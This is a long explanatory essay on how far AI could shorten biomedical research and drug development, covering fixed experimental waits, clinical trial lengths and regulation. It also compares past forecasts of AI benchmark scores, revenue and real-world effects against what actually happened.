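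One model's example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of those 12 months are fixed, so AI can shorten only the other nine. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, the project takes 24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 19.5 months. If it makes cognitive work 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up.

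Work with live animals usually involves longer waits. Suppose a project needs twelve months of physical work, and nine of those are spent waiting for tumours in mice to grow, respond to a drug and become resistant. Only the other three months of work can go faster.

| Speed-up (cognitive, physical) | 3 months fixed | 9 months fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 36 months |
| 2 and 2 | 19.5 months | 22.5 months |
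| 100 and none | 12.2 months | 12.2 months |
| 100 and 25 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months |
| Unlimited | 3 months | 9 months |

If nine of the 36 months are fixed, speeding up the rest can make the work at most four times faster overall. Speed-up factors of 100 and 25 already bring the total within 11 days of the nine-month minimum, so a much better model would hardly help.

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If one stage takes 20% of a project and becomes 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if that stage were instantaneous, the figure would be only 1.25. According to the paper, the stages of real workflows also overlap. People often read, write and plan the next experiment while the current one is running. Hebenstreit and colleagues' formula leaves out both this overlap and the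 idle time between tasks, and they expect the two errors to partly cancel out.

### Where the factors come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues searched for studies from the five years to March 2025 that reported how much AI or automation had sped up a research task. They found 20 reported speedups in 16 publications. Most were either less than threefold or much higher, above tenfold for physical tasks and above 50-fold for cognitive ones. They used a factor of 2 for the speedup current systems could give across a whole project, and factors of 100 and 25 for "maximum-level" AI, a future system that does expert research with little supervision.

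The high factors are therefore speed-ups already reported for particular tasks with systems from early 2025 or before. They are not upper bounds on later systems, and they don't show that any system could speed up every part of a project by that much. For instance, an AI system called PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes each, while human editors report spending 10 to 40 hours on one. That is a speed-up of 75 to 300 times at writing summaries, but it doesn't follow that the same system could plan an experiment 100 times faster than a biologist.

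Some of the physical figures measure throughput, the amount of work done per week, rather than how soon one result arrives. In one study, a robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days. A person taking half a day for each would have needed 344 days, so the robot was about 40 times faster. But it handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock. A laboratory that needs the result of one experiment before it can plan the next would gain much less.

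Other figures are projections. An automated protein-engineering project took six months, compared with six to twelve by the usual methods, and its developers thought continuous operation might reduce this to one or two weeks. Hebenstreit and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may be more likely to publish impressive speed-ups than small ones.

### Eight researchers' doubts

Hebenstreit and colleagues then surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led projects published in prominent journals. The projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example, and 73% of that time was cognitive work. The researchers judged whether the factors of 100 and 25 were plausible for their own projects.

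Seven of the eight thought the factors for running experiments and for generating hypotheses were each too high, and all seven who answered about designing experiments said the same of that factor. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, as did four of eight for writing the manuscript.

Eight people are too few for these proportions to mean much, and their doubts are forecasts rather than measurements. Even allowing for their doubts, if physical work went only 5 times faster and cognitive work only 10 times faster, the 36-month project would take 24/10 + 9/5 + 3 = 7.2 months, which is still a fivefold speed-up.

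A bigger problem is that much of the "cognitive" time is waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. An AI reviewer that finished in a minute would save those six hours, but the paper might still wait 17 weeks for an editor and the other reviewers. If six of the 24 cognitive months were such waits and nobody changed the procedures, the project would take at least nine months, however good the AI was. This is the same limit as in the mouse example, but journals and ethics committees could decide to remove it.

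### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its creation. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

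He starts from a guess that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 more years to realise that it could edit genes. He thinks most such discoveries don't depend on each other, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once and raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

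Amodei does not expect 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stop improving once it is slightly smarter than the best people. But if fixed waits already take up most of a project, as in the table, a smarter AI helps only if it finds a way to avoid them.

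The CRISPR example supports him less than it seems to. In 2005, biologists worked out that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses by matching it to sequences in databases that had barely existed in the 1980s. Part of the delay was therefore a wait for data, which even a cleverer biologist in 1990 could not have avoided.

Jacob Kimmel, whose company studies ageing, puts more weight on this kind of limit. He told Transformer that biomedicine will depend on "our ability to go out and gather the most useful observations", as well as on cleverness. He also doubts that robots will soon gather them, because bench work requires many small decisions based on faint signals and no machine yet matches the human hand. Semafor, by contrast, predicts that within years humanoid robots will handle mice and slice tissue in laboratories that run around the clock. If so, a laboratory where people now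 work 40 hours a week could do about four times as much hands-on work, though its mice would still take as long to grow.

Amodei also lists missing data and the speed of cells and animals among the limits on intelligence. He and Kimmel disagree mainly about how soon AI will find ways around these limits, and neither offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

### How long trials take

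Clinical trials are the longest wait in the breast cancer project. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) collects these figures from earlier studies:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average length of clinical trials, 2008 to 2013 | 83.1 months |
| Average length of clinical trials, 2014 to 2018 | 89.8 months |
| Median clinical development of an innovative drug | 8.3 years |
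| Whole path from research to approval | 12 to 15 years |
| Drugs entering phase 1 that reach approval | 7.9% |
| Review by the FDA | 9.9 months, down from 26.6 in 1992 |

The average trial lengths appear to cover all the phases a drug goes through, not a single trial, and the figures are several years old. OpenAI also has an interest in describing drug development as slow and AI as the remedy.

If AI cut the time before the first trial to zero and clinical development still took 8.3 years, a development process of 12 to 15 years would be 1.4 to 1.8 times faster. In the past, improving individual steps has not been enough to make drug research more productive overall. According to OpenAI, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, even though DNA sequencing has improved a billionfold and one method of making new compounds 800-fold.

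Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a large trial to tell so small a benefit from chance. He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators cleared in about nine months, and thinks drugs that work very well could realistically go from start to finish in about a year.

Statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the size of the benefit, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. A breast cancer trial that needs 800 patients and enrols 20 a month takes 40 months to recruit them, and following the last patient for five years brings the total to 100 months. With 200 patients, recruitment takes 10 months, but the follow-up still takes five years, so the trial lasts 70 months.

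Amodei later suggested, in a February 2026 interview, that trials might take one year. Teslo replied that a better drug raises a trial's chance of success, but that the trial's length depends on recruitment, regulation and how soon the outcome appears. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and results in these rats predict so well which drugs will work that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases.

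Drug companies therefore already have, for this disease, something like the reliable candidates that AI might provide for other diseases. But their trials are still long. Fractures are rare, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Teslo attributes this to the cost of trials, though cheap existing treatments may also discourage investment.

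The vaccine trials were quick partly because infections were common during the pandemic, so differences between the groups soon appeared. Results for the breast cancer drug would take longer than for the vaccines but less time than for osteoporosis. If most patients with resistant tumours relapse within a year on existing treatment, a trial could show in little more than a year that a new drug prevents most relapses. Investigators can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Doctors would still have to wait to learn how many patients remained well after five years, but they could prescribe the drug in the meantime.

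### Faster trials, more trials and fewer failures

People who say AI will "speed up" medicine may mean that each project will finish sooner, that more projects will run at once, or that fewer will fail. The figures above show how different the results would be for 100 drugs that enter trials together:

| Change | Drugs approved | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 8 | 8.3 years |
| Trials take half as long | About 8 | 4.2 years |
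| Ten times as many drugs enter trials | About 79 | 8.3 years |
| The success rate doubles | About 16 | 8.3 years |

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law, to argue that adding workers can get more done in the same time, even when it does not speed up a fixed job.

More candidates would improve the odds for the breast cancer patients. One drug has a 7.9% chance of approval, while ten would have a 56% chance of at least one approval if their results were independent. But drugs aimed at the same protein tend to fail for the same reason. Ten trials also need ten times as many patients, and there may not be enough people with the right kind of tumour.

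Fewer failures can also save time if a company tests drugs one after another. Suppose each test takes three years. If 30% of drugs pass, the company needs 3.3 attempts on average, or ten years, to find one that works. If 60% pass, it needs five years. Better drugs don't shorten a trial, as Teslo rightly says, but they can shorten the search for one that works by making some trials unnecessary.

Amodei's forecast is about the output of a whole field, so it could come true for laboratory discoveries even if no single experiment went faster. It is harder to meet for treatments, because a drug that entered trials two years after powerful AI arrived, and then took the usual 8.3 years, would reach patients after his ten-year limit. More or better drug candidates would therefore not be enough to fulfill his forecast for medicine without shorter trials.

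### Which waits are really fixed

The formula treats non-compressible time as a constant, but the waits in a real project have different causes.

| Wait | Usual length | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | 50 to 138 days on average | New procedures, or software that checks applications |
| Cell growth | Days to weeks | Faster-growing cells, or methods that need no living cells |
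| Tumour growth in mice | Months | Better cell models or simulations |
| Recruiting patients | Months to years | Larger benefits, more hospitals, better matching of patients to trials |
| Five-year remission | Five years | An earlier sign that reliably predicts it |

Nobody can make a given human cell line divide ten times faster, but a researcher can sometimes choose an experiment that doesn't depend on how fast the cells divide. For example, the cell-free method that GPT-5 optimised with Ginkgo's robots makes proteins without growing new cells for each mixture. But some waits can't be removed without changing the research question. In the survey, one researcher mentioned a project that had to measure an effect three months after treatment.

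The total wait also depends on how many rounds of experiments a laboratory has to run. The nine months in the mouse example could be three rounds of three months, each testing an idea that came from the results of the one before. A system that picked the right idea first would need only one round, and a laboratory with enough mice could test all three ideas at once. Either would save six months without making the mice grow faster. With the factors of 100 and 25, the project would then take 3.4 months instead of 9.4.

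Hebenstreit and colleagues exclude this possibility, along with replacing experiments by simulation, because they wanted estimates for research as people do it now and considered larger changes too hard to predict. The twelvefold ceiling in their example and the fourfold ceiling in the mouse example therefore hold only while laboratories keep doing the same experiments. Whether simulations can replace the mice depends largely on whether anyone has the measurements needed to build the simulations.

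#### Earlier endpoints

A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures, and a surrogate endpoint is an early sign that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to appear, such as survival. Surrogates already make some trials shorter. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that the FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private investment, which the study attributed to their shorter trials.

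AI could search old trial data for new surrogate endpoints, but regulators must also accept them. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo attributes the delay to data scattered among companies, weak funding and an unclear regulatory process, rather than to scientific difficulty. A better AI model alone would not have removed those obstacles.

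#### Regulation and adoption

Amodei gave regulation more weight in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume most candidates are ineffective or unsafe. Without reform, he wrote, AI would "simply jam or overload this system". He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, and for replacing some control patients with data from other sources. His timetable therefore depends partly on political decisions, which can't be predicted by testing models.

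Teslo also wants reform, but she would start by making early human trials easier to run, because AI needs data from people to design better drugs. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders told her informally that patients there get their first dose about twice as soon as in the United States. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) reports that the agency's 2027 budget request proposes a similar route for some early studies. This route could save months early in development, but it would not shorten the large trials at the end.

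Models call for caution because their predictions can contain errors that show up only in patients. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues that regulators should test models used for approval against patients' outcomes, not just against other models. For five-year remission, the first such test could take five years. Later drugs could then benefit from the result if they work similarly enough for the prediction to hold.

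FDA review times have fallen since 1992, which shows that institutional waits can shrink, but that change took decades. All eight researchers in Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. One said that the high initial cost of automation requires "phenomenal trust in results". A laboratory may therefore keep working at its old speed for years after a faster method exists. A forecaster who measures only what AI can do will expect the breast cancer drug too soon.

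## How past forecasts turned out

The eight researchers who doubted that AI could speed up their projects a hundredfold may be right, but nobody can check yet. Many older predictions about AI can be checked because their dates have passed. Predictions of test scores need to be judged separately from predictions about laboratories, hospitals and markets, because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

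### Test scores rose sooner than most forecasters expected

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. At the end of that month, Google's Minerva scored about 50%. The forecasters were too low again for 2023, but that year's MATH result fell close to the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast range, at the 41st percentile.

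The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, found the same error in a larger tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about risks to humanity. FRI graded the 38 questions with known answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

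| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single outcome that was given a 2.3% chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since about one in 43 such outcomes would happen even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. It is harder to attribute four results that all exceeded expectations to bad luck, although the four are not independent, because they all depended on the same general improvement in language models.

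FRI later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading forecasters, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median answer was after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, only months after the survey. The researchers compared models with the teams only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had no current score to start from. Much of their error was therefore about what AI could already do, or nearly do. Gringras and Salahshoor found that published tests usually cover older models, so anyone who relied on those tests could easily have made the same mistake.

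Recent forecasts have been too low. In late 2025, the median expert in FRI's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and four earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

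In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

Forecasting itself is another case. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected that they were the wrong tool because they did not seem good at producing new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still thinks he was probably right about the models of that time, but he has dropped that explanation. On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest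 with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extrapolate trends had long expected this in 2026 or 2027. That would make them nearly right, though a recollection after the event is weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

### Radiologists and novices at the bench

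The best-known failed forecast about AI in medicine came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

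In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would read images better than radiologists within five years, and advised that people stop training radiologists. The prediction about images had better support than the advice. In 2020, Google researchers reported in Nature that their system had outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms. The advice also assumed, among other things, that reading images is nearly all of a radiologist's job and that hospitals would not order more scans. Tests of image reading could not have checked these assumptions, which were about how hospitals work.

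The wet-lab trial of novices offers a cleaner comparison, because forecasters committed themselves to numbers before they knew the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would finish the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
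|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both completion rates. Their error was mostly in overestimating novices, since they expected models to raise the rate by only a third, while superforecasters expected it to double. There were so few virologists that the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

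The trial clearly refuted the median forecast that 27% of novices with models would finish, and the expected gain of 15 percentage points. But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out any of the ratios in the table. The case is much better evidence that forecasters underrated how hard the tasks were than that they overrated the models, although people often cite it as proof of the latter.

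After seeing the result, forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is a large drop from their earlier forecast of 27% after such an inconclusive trial, and models have improved since, so the new forecasts could turn out too low.

### The 2025 survey, question by question

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to predict where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group already believed in fast progress. The table gives their median forecasts alongside the earlier cases.

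| Made | Forecasters | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test scores and contests** | | | | |
| 2021 | Steinhardt's contestants | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | About 50% | Too low |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in FRI's tournament | 7% to 20% chance of the scores reached on three benchmarks | Models reached all three | Too low |
| 2022 | The same superforecasters | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Gold-medal level | Too low |
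| Before April 2025 | 46 experts and 22 forecasters | AI matches the top virology team after 2030 | April 2025 | Too low |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 on RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.13 | Nearly right |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | Nearly right |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.9% | Slightly too high |
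| 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 60% on OSWorld (using a computer) | 72.6% | Too low |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 62% on Cybench (computer security) | 82% | Too low |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
| **Results in the world** | | | | |
| 2016 | Hinton | No need to train radiologists | Mayo Clinic employs 55% more | Too high |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion annualised revenue for three AI companies | $30.4 billion | Too low |
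| 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 2% of Americans call technology the top national problem | About 0.6% | Too high |
| 2025 | 77 forecasters | 27% of novices with models finish | 5.2% | Too high |

The survey's close forecasts are less impressive on inspection. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the overall forecast was accurate partly because these errors offset each other. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert, the final result covered only five of the seven tasks.

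Forecasters may have overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they misjudged the test rather than the models. They expected scores to level off near 90%. The Decoder later described an OpenAI audit that found faulty checks in at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed. That is about 82 of the test's 500 problems, enough to keep many scores close to 80%.

Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch concluded from their explanations that some had judged the test to be hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish scores that suggested an ability to carry out cyberattacks.

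Revenue surprised forecasters even more. They started from $4.7 billion, a figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined total was nearer $6.4 billion. Even tripling that newer figure, at the highest growth rate forecasters commonly used, would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

Many respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue. Many people were therefore wrong about revenue and overconfident in their forecasts.

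One group of questions fits neither half of the table. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Epoch counts this as an underestimate of how much models help people without expertise. But the rating is a company's judgement about danger, and the wet-lab trial, which used models from the same year, found no clear increase in the number of novices who finished.

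### Two chemists grade themselves

In 2021 Glen Hocky and Andrew White wrote an article predicting that language models would change chemistry. A journal editor rejected it because the benefits for chemists were "not sufficiently clear". In *Looking back and to the future*, Hocky and White (2026) reviewed their predictions and judged six right, three partly right and two wrong.

Some past forecasts were right that language models would let a research group do more, that students would use them to cheat, and that models could make up for their weaknesses by writing code or calling other software. The forecast that models would make scientists better programmers was only partly right, since many people now copy the models' code without thinking much about it.

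Both predictions the forecasters marked as wrong assumed that a present limitation would last. In 2021 a model's answer depended heavily on exact wording, so they expected "prompt engineering" to become a vital skill, but newer models made careful wording much less important. They also expected a price of one to three cents per query to limit use, but companies gave capable models away far sooner than the forecasters had thought likely.

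The forecasters list four developments they did not foresee at all, including agents and models trained to reason. Grading only the predictions someone made would miss these developments, which were among the most important changes of the period.

Some of the grades are generous. Hocky and White mark the prediction that chemists would settle on fewer programming languages as correct, even though they say it "has not fully borne out yet". Few of the predictions had dates or numbers, so another reader could mark them differently. White also leads science at FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, and holds shares in three companies that automate parts of scientific discovery.

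Even so, the article is evidence that people sometimes expect too little of AI in practice. The two chemists predicted widespread practical use when an editor doubted it, but still underestimated how quickly the tools would spread. The tools succeeded mostly in writing, teaching and programming. The chemists report that automated laboratories remain limited to a few examples.

They expect models to become better than a typical scientist at judging whether an idea is new, and agents that test their own hypotheses to become common. They think discoveries on the scale of quantum mechanics would take far longer, because models still get worse as a long task goes on. That argument again depends on a current limitation lasting.

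### Does the pattern hold?

Judging by the table, forecasters seem to underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects. Seven of the ten forecasts about scores were too low, and three of the four about practical effects were too high.

The part about scores has better support, but the seven errors are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Two of the contests used the same benchmark, MATH. Better reasoning models raised scores on many tests at once, so anyone who failed to foresee them would have been wrong on all of those tests. FRI also ran most of the surveys and tends to highlight surprising results. In the AI Digest survey, a group that expected fast progress came close on several benchmarks, so the error isn't inevitable.

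There is very little evidence for the part about practical effects. People remember Hinton's remark because it was wrong, and nobody kept a list of all the 2016 predictions about AI in medicine. Public concern about technology is a poor measure of what AI does. The only remaining evidence is the wet-lab trial, where much of the forecast error came from misjudging how hard the tasks were.

Revenue is a direct counterexample to the broad claim that practical effects always arrive later than forecasters expect. What customers pay is a practical effect, and even enthusiasts predicted only about half of the actual revenue. That doesn't show that customers got their money's worth, let alone that patients got better drugs.

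The cases fit somewhat better with a different division, between changes that spread as software, which forecasters may underestimate, and changes that depend on physical work or institutions, which they may overestimate. A few climate technology questions in the 2022 tournament fit this idea. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the result was 0.01 million. If the idea is right, people would tend to expect AI to start choosing good targets for the resistant breast tumour later than it will, and expect the finished drug sooner than it will arrive. The idea was formed after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on new forecasts.

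Simple methods also deserve more weight than they usually get. Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than formulas that extended the existing trend or assumed no change. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, but there was no good evidence that the median beat the trend formula. Many of these questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which suit such formulas. Forecasting can still be informative in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which collective forecasts mostly matched how often events happened, with consistent bias in some important areas.

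### Current forecasts about AI-discovered drugs

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters what share of US sales of recently approved drugs would come from drugs that AI had discovered. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these medians:

| Year | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | Similar |
| 2030 | 5% | Similar |
| 2040 | 25% | 45% |

A quarter of experts expected 10% or less for 2040, and another quarter expected 50% or more. Superforecasters usually predict less AI progress than experts do, but FRI found that drug discovery was the only subject on which they predicted more.

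Respondents with high forecasts pointed to good results in phase 1 trials and expected AI to be a standard tool in drug discovery by 2040. They added that one very successful drug could account for a large share of sales. Those with low forecasts replied that approval takes about ten years, that the early advantage disappears in phase 2, and that drug companies are slow to change their methods.

Whether a forecast comes true depends heavily on what counts as discovery, as with claims about past approvals. If every company uses AI somewhere in its research by 2040, people may call nearly every new drug "AI-discovered", even if the drugs are no better and arrive no sooner. A high forecast can therefore come true without any benefit to patients. Patients could also benefit even if a high forecast proves wrong, because a cure for a rare cancer might save many lives but barely affect total sales.

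Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* quotes a narrower prediction from Diogo Rau, an executive at Eli Lilly, that an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030. The word "could" makes his prediction almost impossible to prove wrong.

Past errors are a poor basis for correcting these figures because they went in both directions. People expected too much from AI in radiology, which suggests lowering the figures, and too little revenue, which suggests raising them. The 2040 question is also 15 years out, further than any forecast in the table. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks, so a good recent record doesn't show whom to believe about 2040.

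Some survey results need careful reading because of what the question asked. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised its first report on the panel after readers noticed an error in how it had framed one question. That question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, not how likely each speed was. The drug question, by contrast, asked directly about sales.

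### What wrong forecasts cost

A median date is often the wrong number to plan by, because it can be worth preparing for an ability that will probably not arrive in time. Suppose that preparing costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $20 million if the ability arrives. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of arrival in time is above 5%. For Olympiad gold by July 2025, the experts gave a chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. An organisation with those costs that needed to be ready by that date would have prepared if it had trusted the experts, but not if it had trusted the superforecasters.

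When people confidently underestimate what AI will do, safeguards come late. In FRI's biosecurity survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average.

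These figures are opinions, and they appear unstable. The same experts said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the top virology team. After AI had done so, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event. The two groups were different people, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. The argument about timing is stronger. A government that used the median forecast to plan to have screening ready when models reached expert level on the virology test would have been at least five years late.

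Low expectations can also delay useful research. Suppose a cancer charity decides in 2026 that AI will never be good at choosing targets, and so doesn't pay for repeated samples from patients with resistant breast tumours. If a capable system arrives in 2030 and the charity only then starts collecting samples, which takes five years, the data won't be ready until 2035. If the charity had started in 2026, the data would have been ready in 2031, and human researchers could have used them even if no such system had appeared.

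Expecting too much of AI can also do harm. Training a radiologist in the United States takes at least five years after medical school, so a hospital that had followed Hinton's advice to stop training them could not have reversed that decision quickly. A funder who thinks that models will soon replace animal studies and clinical trials might cut support for the laboratories and hospitals that run them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a recurring gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test. Moving money from testing to generating more proposals would widen that gap.

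Failed promises also make people doubt later claims, including true ones. A patient who hears in 2026 that a cure is five years away, and is still waiting in 2031, has good reason to doubt the next announcement. Amodei's remark that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive suggests that AI companies already have this problem. Such distrust could make it harder to recruit patients for a trial of a drug that works.
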